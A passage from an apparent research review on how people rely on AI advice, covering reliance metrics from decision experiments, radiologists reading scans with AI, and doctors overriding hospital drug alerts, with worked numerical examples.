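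Companies would have to record planners' reasons before the sales come in to learn which ones are worth acting on. Fildes and Goodwin recommend this, and 69% of the companies in their survey said they did it, but none of the four companies they observed collected the information effectively. According to the 2023 draft, none of the datasets in the reanalysis contained documented reasons for the changes either. Doherty thinks such reasons would be very hard to test even if companies recorded them. Doherty is probably right about a single forecast, but over hundreds of forecasts a company could at least compare changes that planners attributed to a promotion with changes they gave no reason for. It could also give the promotion calendar to a random half of its planners and see whose changes improved.

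## Experiments in which people accept or reject AI advice

A demand planner can change a forecast by any amount, but many other decisions have only a few possible answers, such as whether a review is fake or whether to release a defendant. Researchers study how people use AI advice on such questions by setting tasks with known answers. They can also ask participants to answer before they see the AI's answer, which many workplaces never do. Comparing each person's answers before and after the advice shows what they changed and whether the change helped.

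### Four outcomes when the answers differ

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's verdict and answered again. When the first answer and the verdict differ, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Person keeps the first answer | Person changes to the AI's answer |
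|---|---|---|
| First answer right, AI wrong | rightly kept | wrongly changed |
| First answer wrong, AI right | wrongly kept | rightly changed |

Schemmer and colleagues summarise these in two ratios:

relative AI reliance = rightly changed ÷ (rightly changed + wrongly kept)

relative self-reliance = rightly kept ÷ (rightly kept + wrongly changed)

Relative AI reliance is the share of a person's mistakes that they fixed after seeing correct advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of right answers that they kept after seeing wrong advice. Someone who always chose the better answer would score 1 on both.

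The ratios leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. If someone calls a review fake, sees that the AI also calls it fake, and keeps their answer, the record looks the same whether they trust the AI completely or ignore it. In the insurance example, the reviewer let 40 of the AI's errors through, but without the reviewer's first answers, nobody can tell how many of those errors the reviewer would have made alone. Schemmer and colleagues consider this distinction ethically important, because leading someone to abandon a right answer is different from repeating a mistake they had already made.

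AI advice can affect people even when it agrees with their answer, but these ratios cannot measure that effect. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with advice from two AI systems. When one system confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other system's correct advice 64.5% of the time.

The AI in the hotel-review experiment was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers selected reviews so that half its verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdicts, and the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced each verdict.

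| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.59% | 38.87% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.87% | 69.45% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.50% | 53.85% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.94% | 56.30% |

The highlights raised relative AI reliance, though with only borderline significance, and the small drop in relative self-reliance could easily be chance. Participants without highlights switched after 28.13% of wrong verdicts and 29.59% of right ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. They kept 71.87% of their right answers when the advice was wrong because they seldom changed any answer. Schemmer and colleagues take that figure as a sign that these participants could recognise wrong advice, which seems too generous. Participants with highlights switched after 30.55% of wrong verdicts and 38.87% of right ones, which suggests a modest ability to tell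 good advice from bad.

### Why following the AI and being right need separate measures

Many studies record only how often people follow the AI, or only how accurate people's decisions are. Schoeffer and colleagues use an example with ten yes-or-no decisions to show why neither figure is enough. Suppose the AI is right on seven, and two people each follow seven of its recommendations, so both follow it as often as it is right. If one rejects the three wrong recommendations, that person gets all ten decisions right. If the other rejects three right ones, that person gets only four right.

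People can also reach the same accuracy by following the AI too rarely or too often. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two kinds of explanation for this AI, each raising people's accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first, people follow only 30% of recommendations, all of them right, but reject another 40% that were also right. With the second, they follow 90%, including every wrong one, and the 10% they reject were all right. The first group would benefit from trusting the AI more, while the second needs help finding its errors.

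Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which the AI was right 67.4% of the time. Participants who saw the AI's explanations followed 85.9% of its recommendations and were right in 61.5% of cases. Per 100 decisions, they corrected about 4 of the AI's errors and introduced 10 of their own. Someone who followed the same share of recommendations at random would have been right about 62.5% of the time, so participants did no better than chance at choosing which recommendations to override.

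People can also outperform the AI by chance. In the ten-decision example, someone who followed seven recommendations chosen at random would beat the AI 18.3% of the time. With 100 decisions and a 60%-accurate AI, someone who followed 95 recommendations chosen at random would beat it about 31% of the time. A small experiment in which the team outperforms the AI is therefore weak evidence that the person can spot the AI's mistakes.

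### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

Researchers also disagree about what counts as over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues apply the term to any single case in which someone gives up a right answer to follow wrong advice. Schoeffer and colleagues apply it to a person who follows the AI more often than the AI is right. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point to a resulting contradiction. Teams often do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow the AI too little. But in some of the same studies, most of the lost performance comes from accepting wrong advice, which researchers call over-reliance.

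Guo and colleagues treat the final decision as a choice between the person's first answer and the AI's. The rate of following is how often the person chooses the AI's answer when the two disagree. They compare the person's actual score with three other scores.

The rational baseline is the score from always using whichever source is better on average, the person or the AI. The rational benchmark is the best expected score from choosing between them case by case. It assumes a decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information. The third score, which Guo and colleagues call the mis-reliant rational benchmark, is the best expected score this ideal decision-maker can get while following the AI exactly as often as the real person did. The decision-maker ranks the cases where the person and the AI disagree by how much better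 the AI's answer is likely to be, then follows the AI from the top of the list down until they reach the person's rate.

The gap between the benchmark and the baseline is the most that combining the person and the AI can add. Guo and colleagues measure two losses as shares of this gap:

reliance loss = (benchmark − benchmark at the person's rate) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (benchmark at the person's rate − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

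Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 60 of them. The person accepts the AI's answer on 70 questions, and the AI is right on 45 of those. The person rejects it on the other 30, and the AI is right on 15 of those. For simplicity, assume the benchmark is perfect.

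| Score | How it arises | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | Always follow the AI | 60 |
| Rational benchmark | Follow the AI in exactly the 60 cases where it is right | 100 |
| Benchmark at the person's rate | Follow it in those 60 and in 10 where it is wrong | 90 |
| Actual score | 45 right acceptances and 15 right rejections | 60 |

The reliance loss is (100 − 90) / 40 = 0.25, and the discrimination loss is (90 − 60) / 40 = 0.75. The person accepted 10 more recommendations than the benchmark, and so got 10 fewer answers right. They also rejected 15 right recommendations and accepted 15 wrong ones in their place, and so got another 30 wrong. A warning not to trust the AI so much could recover at most 10 of the 40 lost answers.

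Measuring losses in right answers or money has an advantage over comparing how often people follow the AI, because following it more or less often doesn't always change the expected score. If the person and the AI are equally reliable and nothing distinguishes one case from another, every rate of following gives the same expected score.

Discrimination loss is not a measure of skill. Someone who accepted all 100 recommendations would also score 60, with a reliance loss of 1 and a discrimination loss of 0. They would show no discernment, but their discrimination loss would be 0 because a person who follows every recommendation has no choice about which ones to follow. The person in the example did show some discernment, because accepting 70 recommendations at random would have produced only 54 right answers on average.

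The two losses also describe only the human stage. They take the AI's answers as fixed and measure how well the person used them. If both sources give the same wrong answer, choosing between them cannot help, so that error counts towards neither loss. A company could use the method to decide what kind of training its staff need, but not to divide all of its errors between the staff and the software.

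### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied their method to data from three earlier experiments. The most informative result came from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who gave participants multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and kept the AI's accuracy close to the participants' own. People with AI advice did better than people alone or the AI alone, but adding explanations brought no further measurable improvement. The explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected that participants relied on the AI too much.

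Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was best. This lowered their scores only slightly, because an ideal decision-maker who followed the AI equally often would have scored almost as well as one with no such restriction. Most of the shortfall was discrimination loss, because participants chose poorly which of the AI's answers to accept. Training them to be more suspicious of the AI in general would therefore have helped very little. Guo and colleagues suggest designing explanations that help people tell when the AI is likely to fail.

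In an experiment by Lai and Tan, also on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that always following it would have beaten their actual scores in every condition with AI predictions. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained only slightly by also considering the human answers. The participants could hardly have outperformed the AI, so their failure to do so is weak evidence about how people and AI work together in general.

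Lai and Tan had also found that participants who saw the AI's overall accuracy did better than those who saw a heatmap of important words. Guo and colleagues found that reliance loss was similar in the two groups but discrimination loss was smaller with the accuracy figure. They think the figure gave participants useful information about how the AI's answers related to the truth. This explanation is incomplete, since the figure was the same for every review and could not show which verdicts were wrong.

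In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked online participants, not judges, to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction together with the defendant's profile, and others had to make their own prediction before seeing the AI's. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues found that the baseline was slightly higher for people who saw the AI's prediction immediately, so the same accuracy meant they had achieved less of what was possible.

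In the main analysis, people who answered first followed the AI at closer to the best rate, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. However, in an appendix that estimates the benchmark differently, Guo and colleagues describe the opposite effect on reliance loss. The experiment is therefore not good evidence that answering first improves reliance.

### The problem of hindsight

The perfect benchmark in the worked example is unrealistic. No one could score 100 unless the information in each case revealed exactly when the AI was right. Suppose instead that the available information only sorts the disagreements into two groups of 50, and that the AI is right in 40 of one group and 20 of the other. The best policy is to follow the AI in the first group and the person in the second, for an expected score of 40 + 30 = 70. At the person's rate of 70 acceptances, the best expected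 score is 66. The person's actual score is still 60, so the losses become:

reliance loss = (70 − 66) / (70 − 60) = 0.4

discrimination loss = (66 − 60) / (70 − 60) = 0.6

The person made the same decisions, but their reliance loss increased from 0.25 to 0.4 because the benchmark no longer assumes hindsight.

This problem arises in real experiments whenever cases rarely repeat. A hotel review may appear only once or a few times in the data, so the researchers cannot observe how often the AI is right on reviews exactly like it. If they treat the recorded outcomes as the true probabilities, the ideal decision-maker effectively sees the answers in advance. This overfitting makes the benchmark too high.

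Guo and colleagues use this overfitted score as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases and find the best choice for each group. Using more groups captures more of the information but increases the risk of fitting to chance, so they test the grouping on data held back from the analysis. Their main results use the upper bound, but when they repeated the analysis of Bansal's experiment with grouped cases, discrimination loss was still the main source of lost performance, so that conclusion does not depend on the overfitted score.

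The scale can still mislead when the person and the AI have little to gain from each other, as in Lai and Tan's experiment, because the formulas divide by the gap between benchmark and baseline. If that gap is only two right answers, one extra mistake adds 0.5 to the total loss.

Even a well-estimated benchmark assumes a decision-maker who knows how reliable both sources are in every kind of case, which participants rarely do. Schemmer and colleagues gave their participants a general introduction to the AI but no performance figures, then showed them AI verdicts that were wrong half the time. A large discrimination loss there would show room for improvement, but it would be unfair to blame the participants for all of it.

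### Asking for an answer before showing the advice

To identify disagreements, researchers need to know what a person would have answered without the AI. In Fogliato's experiment, the people who saw the prediction immediately never gave such an answer. Guo and colleagues treat this unaided answer as a draw from the distribution of human answers to the same profile. That may be adequate for group averages, but it can misclassify individuals. For example, someone with an unusual opinion who already agreed with the AI would look like someone who had followed its advice.

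Recording each person's first answer avoids this but changes the task. People who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to abandon it, and Schemmer and colleagues think this could explain why their participants accepted so little correct advice. In an image-classification experiment by Tejeda and colleagues, asking for a first answer brought the rate at which people followed the AI closer to the AI's accuracy, but made final decisions less accurate. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that people followed the AI at a better rate but more often chose the wrong cases in which to follow it. If a hospital or court measured reliance this way, its staff might behave differently during the measurement.

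First answers may also stop being independent of the AI over time. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to tell apart colds, influenza and dengue fever with help from an AI. They observed that repeated advice could influence people's answers even before they saw the next recommendation. Someone who has learned how the AI tends to answer will disagree with it less often. The ratios exclude cases of agreement, so they would miss errors the person had picked up from the AI.

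### Newer ways to separate judgment from willingness to follow

Some recent work borrows from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one response. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to accepting AI advice. Let H be the share of right advice that a person accepts after a wrong first answer, and F the share of wrong advice that they accept after a right one. These are relative AI reliance and one minus relative self-reliance. The standard formulas, which also appear in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), are:

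sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

bias = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Zero sensitivity means the person cannot tell right advice from wrong, and a negative bias means they tend to accept advice. The person in the worked example has H = 0.75 and F = 0.625, so their sensitivity is 0.36 and their bias is −0.50. The averages in the hotel-review experiment imply that the highlights raised sensitivity from 0.04 to 0.23 and lowered bias from 0.56 to 0.40, so people became both better at judging the advice and more willing to accept it.

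The best bias depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* defines over-reliance as having too lenient a standard for accepting AI work, given the stakes. Following AI advice at a rate that is fine for hotel reviews could therefore be far too much for a task where wrong advice can kill someone.

Explanations do not always improve sensitivity. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased the share of recommendations that participants handled correctly by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on how often participants followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. Following a mostly correct AI more often would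 be enough to produce this improvement.

Other researchers have studied how much useful information the AI adds to what the person already knows. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) had 421 people estimate house prices with one of two AI models. The models were about equally accurate, but one used two features whose meaning the researchers had hidden from participants. People's average error fell by 6.24 percentage points with that model and 5.96 with the other. When explanations also highlighted where the AI added information, the gap was wider, with reductions of 6.94 and 5.31 points. An AI's accuracy alone therefore does not determine how much it will help a particular person.

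The same researchers used data from an earlier experiment on detecting deepfakes, which are videos altered or generated by AI, to estimate how much useful information people's decisions contained. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total value of the available information, and people's unaided decisions contained about 15%. When people saw the predictions, their decisions still contained only about 30%, so they left much of the AI's information unused.

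Advice can make decisions worse even when it contains real information. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, model the effect of AI help as the value of its new information minus a penalty for combining it badly with what the person knows. For example, a doctor might read a test result, receive a recommendation based partly on the same result, and count the evidence twice. In the model, when the AI and the person share a moderate amount of evidence, a weak AI can do more harm than good, although an ideal decision-maker would never be worse off for seeing its advice.

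These comparisons treat a better answer as the goal, but effort matters too, as in Lijo's model of checking AI drafts. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that accepting the AI's answer can be rational even for a person who would do better alone. For example, someone who would be right 80% of the time alone might accept advice that is right 75% of the time because the extra five percentage points are not worth an hour's work to them. Guo and colleagues' method would attribute the lost accuracy to that person. But an employer who pays staff per case has helped to cause the loss and could reduce it by changing how they are paid.

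## Radiologists who read scans with an AI

The advice experiments treated the person as a single stage, with one answer before the AI's advice and one after it. But even without advice, a radiologist reading a scan has to look at the right place, notice something unusual there and decide whether it matters. A failure at any of these steps produces the same missed lesion. Researchers began separating the steps decades before hospitals used AI, by recording where radiologists looked.

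### Looking, recognising and deciding

In the 1970s, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded the eye movements of clinicians searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, small growths that can be early cancers. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how Kundel and Nodine sorted the missed nodules. They counted a nodule as looked at if the gaze rested within 2.8 degrees of it, or about 3 cm on a film 60 cm away. They used how long the gaze stayed there to separate nodules the radiologist had not recognised from those the radiologist had recognised but dismissed.

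| Type of error | Where the radiologist looked | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Never at the nodule | about 30% |
| Recognition | At the nodule for less than 600 milliseconds | about 25% |
| Decision | At the nodule for more than 600 milliseconds | about 45% |

So in about 70% of cases, the radiologist had looked at the nodule and still missed it. AI software that marks suspicious places should help with search errors, but a radiologist who has already examined a nodule and dismissed it may dismiss the mark too.

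The boundary between recognition and decision errors is much less reliable than the one between looking and not looking. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, a review of how people miss targets, objects that different abnormalities take different times to recognise, so a single cut-off can misclassify errors. Suppose a radiologist looks at a faint nodule for 700 milliseconds but would have needed a second to recognise it. The method records a decision error, although the radiologist never reached the decision stage. Raising the cut-off to one second would turn some decision errors into recognition errors, even though the radiologists did nothing differently.

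The shares also vary with the type of scan. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, researchers traditionally thought the three errors were about equally common in images of bone, breast and lung. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* cites studies of three-dimensional scans that found different shares. Decision errors were relatively rare in a study of lung screening by computed tomography (CT), which builds a stack of cross-sectional images. When radiologists watched a virtual flight through the colon, most errors were recognition errors and almost none were search errors. A hospital therefore can't assume that the 1970s shares apply to its own scans.

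### Chest X-rays with and without an AI prediction

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied how radiologists weigh advice, which gaze records do not show. The participants were 227 professional radiologists, most of whom worked for companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers. The cases came from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays, so its accuracy is a poor guide to that of current systems.

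Radiologists always saw the X-ray. The researchers randomly varied whether they also saw the AI's probability for each condition, and whether they saw the patient's history, including the doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI had used only the X-ray. For each condition, the radiologist gave a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lung, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

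One group of 159 radiologists read different patients' scans under each of the four combinations. Another 33, at a Vietnamese hospital group, read the same 60 patients' scans under all four, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. A third group of 35 read 50 patients' scans without the AI and then again with it. In the second and third groups, the researchers could compare each radiologist's readings of the same patient with and without the AI.

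The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, measured against a reference answer from five chest specialists. Seeing the patient's history reduced the radiologists' average distance from the reference answer by 4.0%. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their probabilities 18.3% closer to the AI's, but did not measurably improve their accuracy on average. Stage removal would therefore give the AI almost no credit, although most radiologists would have done better by copying it.

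The gains and losses from the AI's predictions roughly cancel on average. The predictions improved readings when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and made them worse when the AI was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but led those who were already confident that the condition was absent to do worse. Someone who used the predictions correctly should never expect to do worse because of them, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for mistakes that could produce these losses.

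### Two mistakes in combining the evidence

Bayes' rule states how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25. The rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the condition is present than if it is absent. Agarwal and colleagues described the radiologists' answers with a version of the rule that can give each source too much or too little weight:

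log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

Correct use of both sources means b = 1 and d = 1, with a likelihood ratio that accounts for what the radiologist already knows. The researchers could not observe that knowledge directly, so they used the probabilities each radiologist had given without the AI. They trained a statistical model to predict the specialists' answer from these probabilities and the AI's prediction. This gave them an estimate of the correct final probability, which they compared with the one the radiologist gave after seeing the AI's prediction.

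The best-fitting model had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's prediction far too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a condition at 20%, and the AI's prediction provides new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16. The odds should rise from 0.25 to 4, a probability of 80%. With a weight of 0.26 on the AI and full weight on the radiologist's own reading, the evidence multiplies the odds by only about 2, and the probability rises to 34%.

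This mistake wastes good advice, but it cannot explain why advice made some readings worse. The second mistake, which Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect, can explain this. Radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had already seen, although both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 50%, then sees that the AI puts it at 30%. Because 30% is above the 10% base rate, the AI's figure looks like evidence for the condition, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence would go from 50% to 79%. But the AI has examined the same shadow, and perhaps it usually gives a much higher figure when such a shadow is a sign of disease. If past cases show that only 40% of patients have the condition when this radiologist says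 50% and the AI says 30%, the radiologist should lower the estimate to 40%.

A radiologist who makes both mistakes ends up at 59% in this example. Underweighting the AI makes the error smaller than it would otherwise be, but the answer is still further from 40% than the original 50%. The 50% and the 30% may both have been reasonable readings of the X-ray, and the radiologist introduced the additional error only when combining them. In an error count, it would fall under the human stage, yet the hospital could prevent it by not showing the prediction in such cases.

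The researchers tested this explanation by sorting readings by how treating the AI as independent evidence would affect each one. In the table, a negative effect means the AI brought radiologists closer to the reference answer.

| Change from treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Observed effect of the AI on error |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too large | 25.1% | −9.5 percentage points |
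| Right direction, but too large | 52.4% | +3.2 percentage points |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 percentage points |

The three effects, weighted by how common they are, add up to almost zero, which matches the lack of an average benefit. Automation neglect alone would have produced an improvement in all three groups.

Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister the model comparison, which assumes that a radiologist's unaided probabilities capture all the information that the radiologist and the AI both took from the image. They also leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a wrong idea of how the AI works. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found automation neglect, so underweighting the AI's predictions is the better-supported of the two mistakes.

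Nearly half of the radiologists (48%) did improve with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite a reanalysis of their data, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), in which radiologists with a more accurate idea of their own ability gained more. For the group as a whole, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best arrangement would give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see its prediction. That conclusion depends on how these radiologists used this AI, and training might change it.

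### Telling AI misses from human misses

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which probably encouraged the radiologists to trust the rest.

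*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 experiment, found that very experienced readers could resist the AI's false alarms. Nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63% of ratings without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of ratings either way. With only 30 ratings per group, the study is too small to show that experience reliably protects against false alarms.

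An AI's help can also make some diagnoses worse while producing a large overall gain. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists diagnosed brain conditions with help from a language model. With that help, 128 of 500 diagnoses changed, 104 for the better and 24 for the worse. Another 10 diagnoses were wrong both with and without the AI.

Errors are easier to follow from one reader to another in breast screening, because many programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned either a radiologist or an AI to read first. The second reader, always a radiologist, then saw the first reader's marks and could keep, remove or add to them. The study used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer, and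 produced 1,760 pairs of readings.

| First reading | Second reader kept the result | Second reader changed the result |
|---|---|---|
| Found a cancer | 303 | 13 dismissed |
| Missed a cancer | 32 | 20 found |
| Raised a false alarm | 201 | 193 removed |
| Correctly clear | 943 | 55 new false alarms |

Both readers missed the cancer in 32 of the 45 final misses. In the other 13, the AI read first and found the cancer, but the second reader dismissed it. Second readers never dismissed a cancer that another radiologist had marked.

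Final accuracy was 80.8% when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did, mainly because the AI raised more false alarms. Sossavi and colleagues call this comparison the total effect of using the AI. They also estimated a controlled direct effect, which compares AI and human first readings that were equally right or wrong. On this measure, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first. They interpret this as closer scrutiny of the AI's work.

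The second comparison is not entirely fair, because some wrong readings are harder to correct than others. Second readers removed 63% of the AI's false alarms about coarse calcium deposits but only 21% of those about benign masses. If a larger share of the human first readers' mistakes were hard to correct, second readers would correct the AI more often even if they scrutinised both equally closely.

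Routine screening can also record a radiologist's first answer. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women in Germany. Radiologists who used the AI first read each mammogram without the AI's detailed findings. If they called it normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software showed an alert prompting them to reconsider. This alert appeared for 2,233 women. Radiologists accepted it for 1,077 of them, and 204 of those 1,077 had cancer. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in scans that the AI had labelled normal.

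The figure of 204 is a reasonable count of cancers that one radiologist missed and the AI caught. The screening programme might have found some of them without the AI, since a second radiologist also read each scan. The study does not count the cancers among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected.

*Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports how panels of radiologists in a Swedish trial handled suspicious mammograms. The panels called back 4.6% of the women whose scans only the AI had flagged, and 14.2% of those whose scans only one radiologist had flagged. Of the women called back, 22% in the first group and 3.4% in the second had cancer. Per scan flagged, the panels therefore found about twice as many cancers from the AI's flags (1.0% against 0.5%) while recalling a third as many women. This suggests that they dismissed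 the AI's flags too readily, though proof would require following the women they did not recall.

The stages are harder to separate if radiologists see the AI's findings from the start. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 chest X-rays from five English hospital trusts. Of 558 patients later diagnosed with lung cancer, 450 had X-rays that both the AI and the radiology report had classed as abnormal. Only the AI had classed the X-ray as abnormal for 53 patients, only the report for 22, and neither for 33.

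Counting 53 human misses and 22 AI misses would be unreliable, because "abnormal" could mean any abnormality, such as an enlarged heart, and not necessarily the cancer. The people writing the reports could also see the AI's marks, so nobody knows how many of the 450 they would have found alone. The trial did not compare reading with and without the AI. It randomised only whether the AI moved suspicious X-rays up the queue, which did not measurably shorten the time to diagnosis.

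The division can also change over time. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) tracked more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs at a US hospital system. Radiologists initially rejected 30% of the clots that the AI reported, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have become less careful about checking it, and the rejection rate alone cannot show which.

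### When the experts disagree

All these counts depend on knowing which reading was right, and that can depend on how experts' opinions are combined. Suppose the AI classifies a condition as present and the radiologist judges it absent. Five experts then put the probability that it is present at 90%, 80%, 40%, 30% and 20%. The average is 52%, so if the panel averages the probabilities, it concludes that the condition is present and the radiologist was wrong. But three of the five experts think the condition is probably absent, so if the panel takes a majority vote, it concludes that the AI was wrong.

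When the AI and the radiologist disagree on a yes-or-no answer, changing the reference answer swaps which of them is right. The same change makes both right or both wrong if they agree. A divided panel therefore makes the comparison between stages least reliable in the cases where the two disagree, which are the cases meant to show which stage is better.

Agarwal and colleagues averaged their five specialists' probabilities and counted a condition as present if the result was above 50%. They also tried a 30% cut-off, used the other participants' readings as the reference, and restricted the analysis to cases where the specialists clearly favoured one answer. The alternative yes-or-no definitions agreed with the original in at least 88.9% of cases, and the main findings held. This is good evidence that borderline cases did not produce the findings, but it does not show that the specialists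 were right, since they could all misread the same image.

A later diagnosis can expose such mistakes. In the English trial, expert reviewers judged 5,783 of the AI's nodule findings to be false alarms, and 150 of these were in patients later diagnosed with lung cancer. If the AI had marked the cancer, its finding was correct and people had wrongly rejected it. But the AI may have marked a different part of the lung, or the reviewers, who judged each type of finding separately, may have called the cancer an opacity instead of a nodule. The 150 cases would therefore need to be re-examined before any could be counted as human errors.

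A better test can supply the reference answer immediately. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) compared an AI with one emergency physician on chest X-rays from 920 patients who also had a CT scan within four hours. The two made partly different errors, and combining their findings caught more disease but raised more false alarms. The CT scans make the division of error more reliable than an expert vote on the X-rays would. However, patients who get a CT scan may be sicker or harder to diagnose, so the shares of error may not apply to everyone who has a chest X-ray.

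In cancer screening, the reference answer often depends on the radiologists under study, because doctors usually perform a biopsy only after a radiologist has seen something suspicious. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* applied an AI to past scans from Norway. If the 70% of scans with the lowest risk scores were counted as negative, the AI missed 1.8% of the cancers that screening had found, while the radiologists had by definition missed none of them. Including interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening result and before the next appointment, changes the comparison. The AI placed 38% of those in the riskiest tenth of scans, although flagging a tenth of all women would also produce many false alarms.

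Counting every interval cancer as a radiologist's mistake would be unfair to radiologists. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) found no visible sign of cancer in 69% of 119 such cases, even in hindsight. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed another 46 and judged that 8 were clear misses, 19 had shown minimal signs and 19 had shown none. The number of human misses is therefore 8, 27 or 46, depending on whether a miss means an obvious cancer, any visible sign or any cancer that appeared later. Even the figure of 8 may be too high, because the reviewers, unlike the radiologists who first read the scans, knew that each woman had developed cancer. The AI had marked the right place in 16 of the 46.

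## Hospital drug alerts that doctors override

Hospital software checks each drug order against the patient's record and may warn the doctor of an allergy, an excessive dose or a dangerous combination of drugs. Many of these systems apply fixed rules rather than learning from data, but they raise the same problem as an AI recommendation. At some hospitals doctors override about nine warnings in ten, and that rate alone doesn't show whether they are ignoring good warnings or dismissing useless ones.

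### One prescription, from record to patient

Suppose a patient is taking vancomycin, an antibiotic that the kidneys clear. A blood test shows a sharp rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, and the laboratory enters the result in the patient's record. A rule in the ordering software compares the result with earlier ones and finds a current order for vancomycin. When the doctor next opens the patient's orders, an alert suggests reducing the dose or stopping the drug. The doctor can do either or defer the decision. A nurse then gives any dose still ordered, and the patient may be injured.

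Any of these steps can go wrong. The laboratory result may be false, the rule may not account for a dose reduction the doctor has already made, or the doctor may dismiss a valid alert. Many errors cause no injury, because a pharmacist stops the dose or the patient tolerates it. Some patients are also injured by drugs that were the best choice available.

The original order resembles the first answer in the advice experiments because the doctor wrote it before seeing the alert. But the order was correct at the time and became unsafe when the patient's kidneys began to fail. If the doctor changes it, the alert has helped without correcting anyone's mistake.

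### Judging the alert and the response separately

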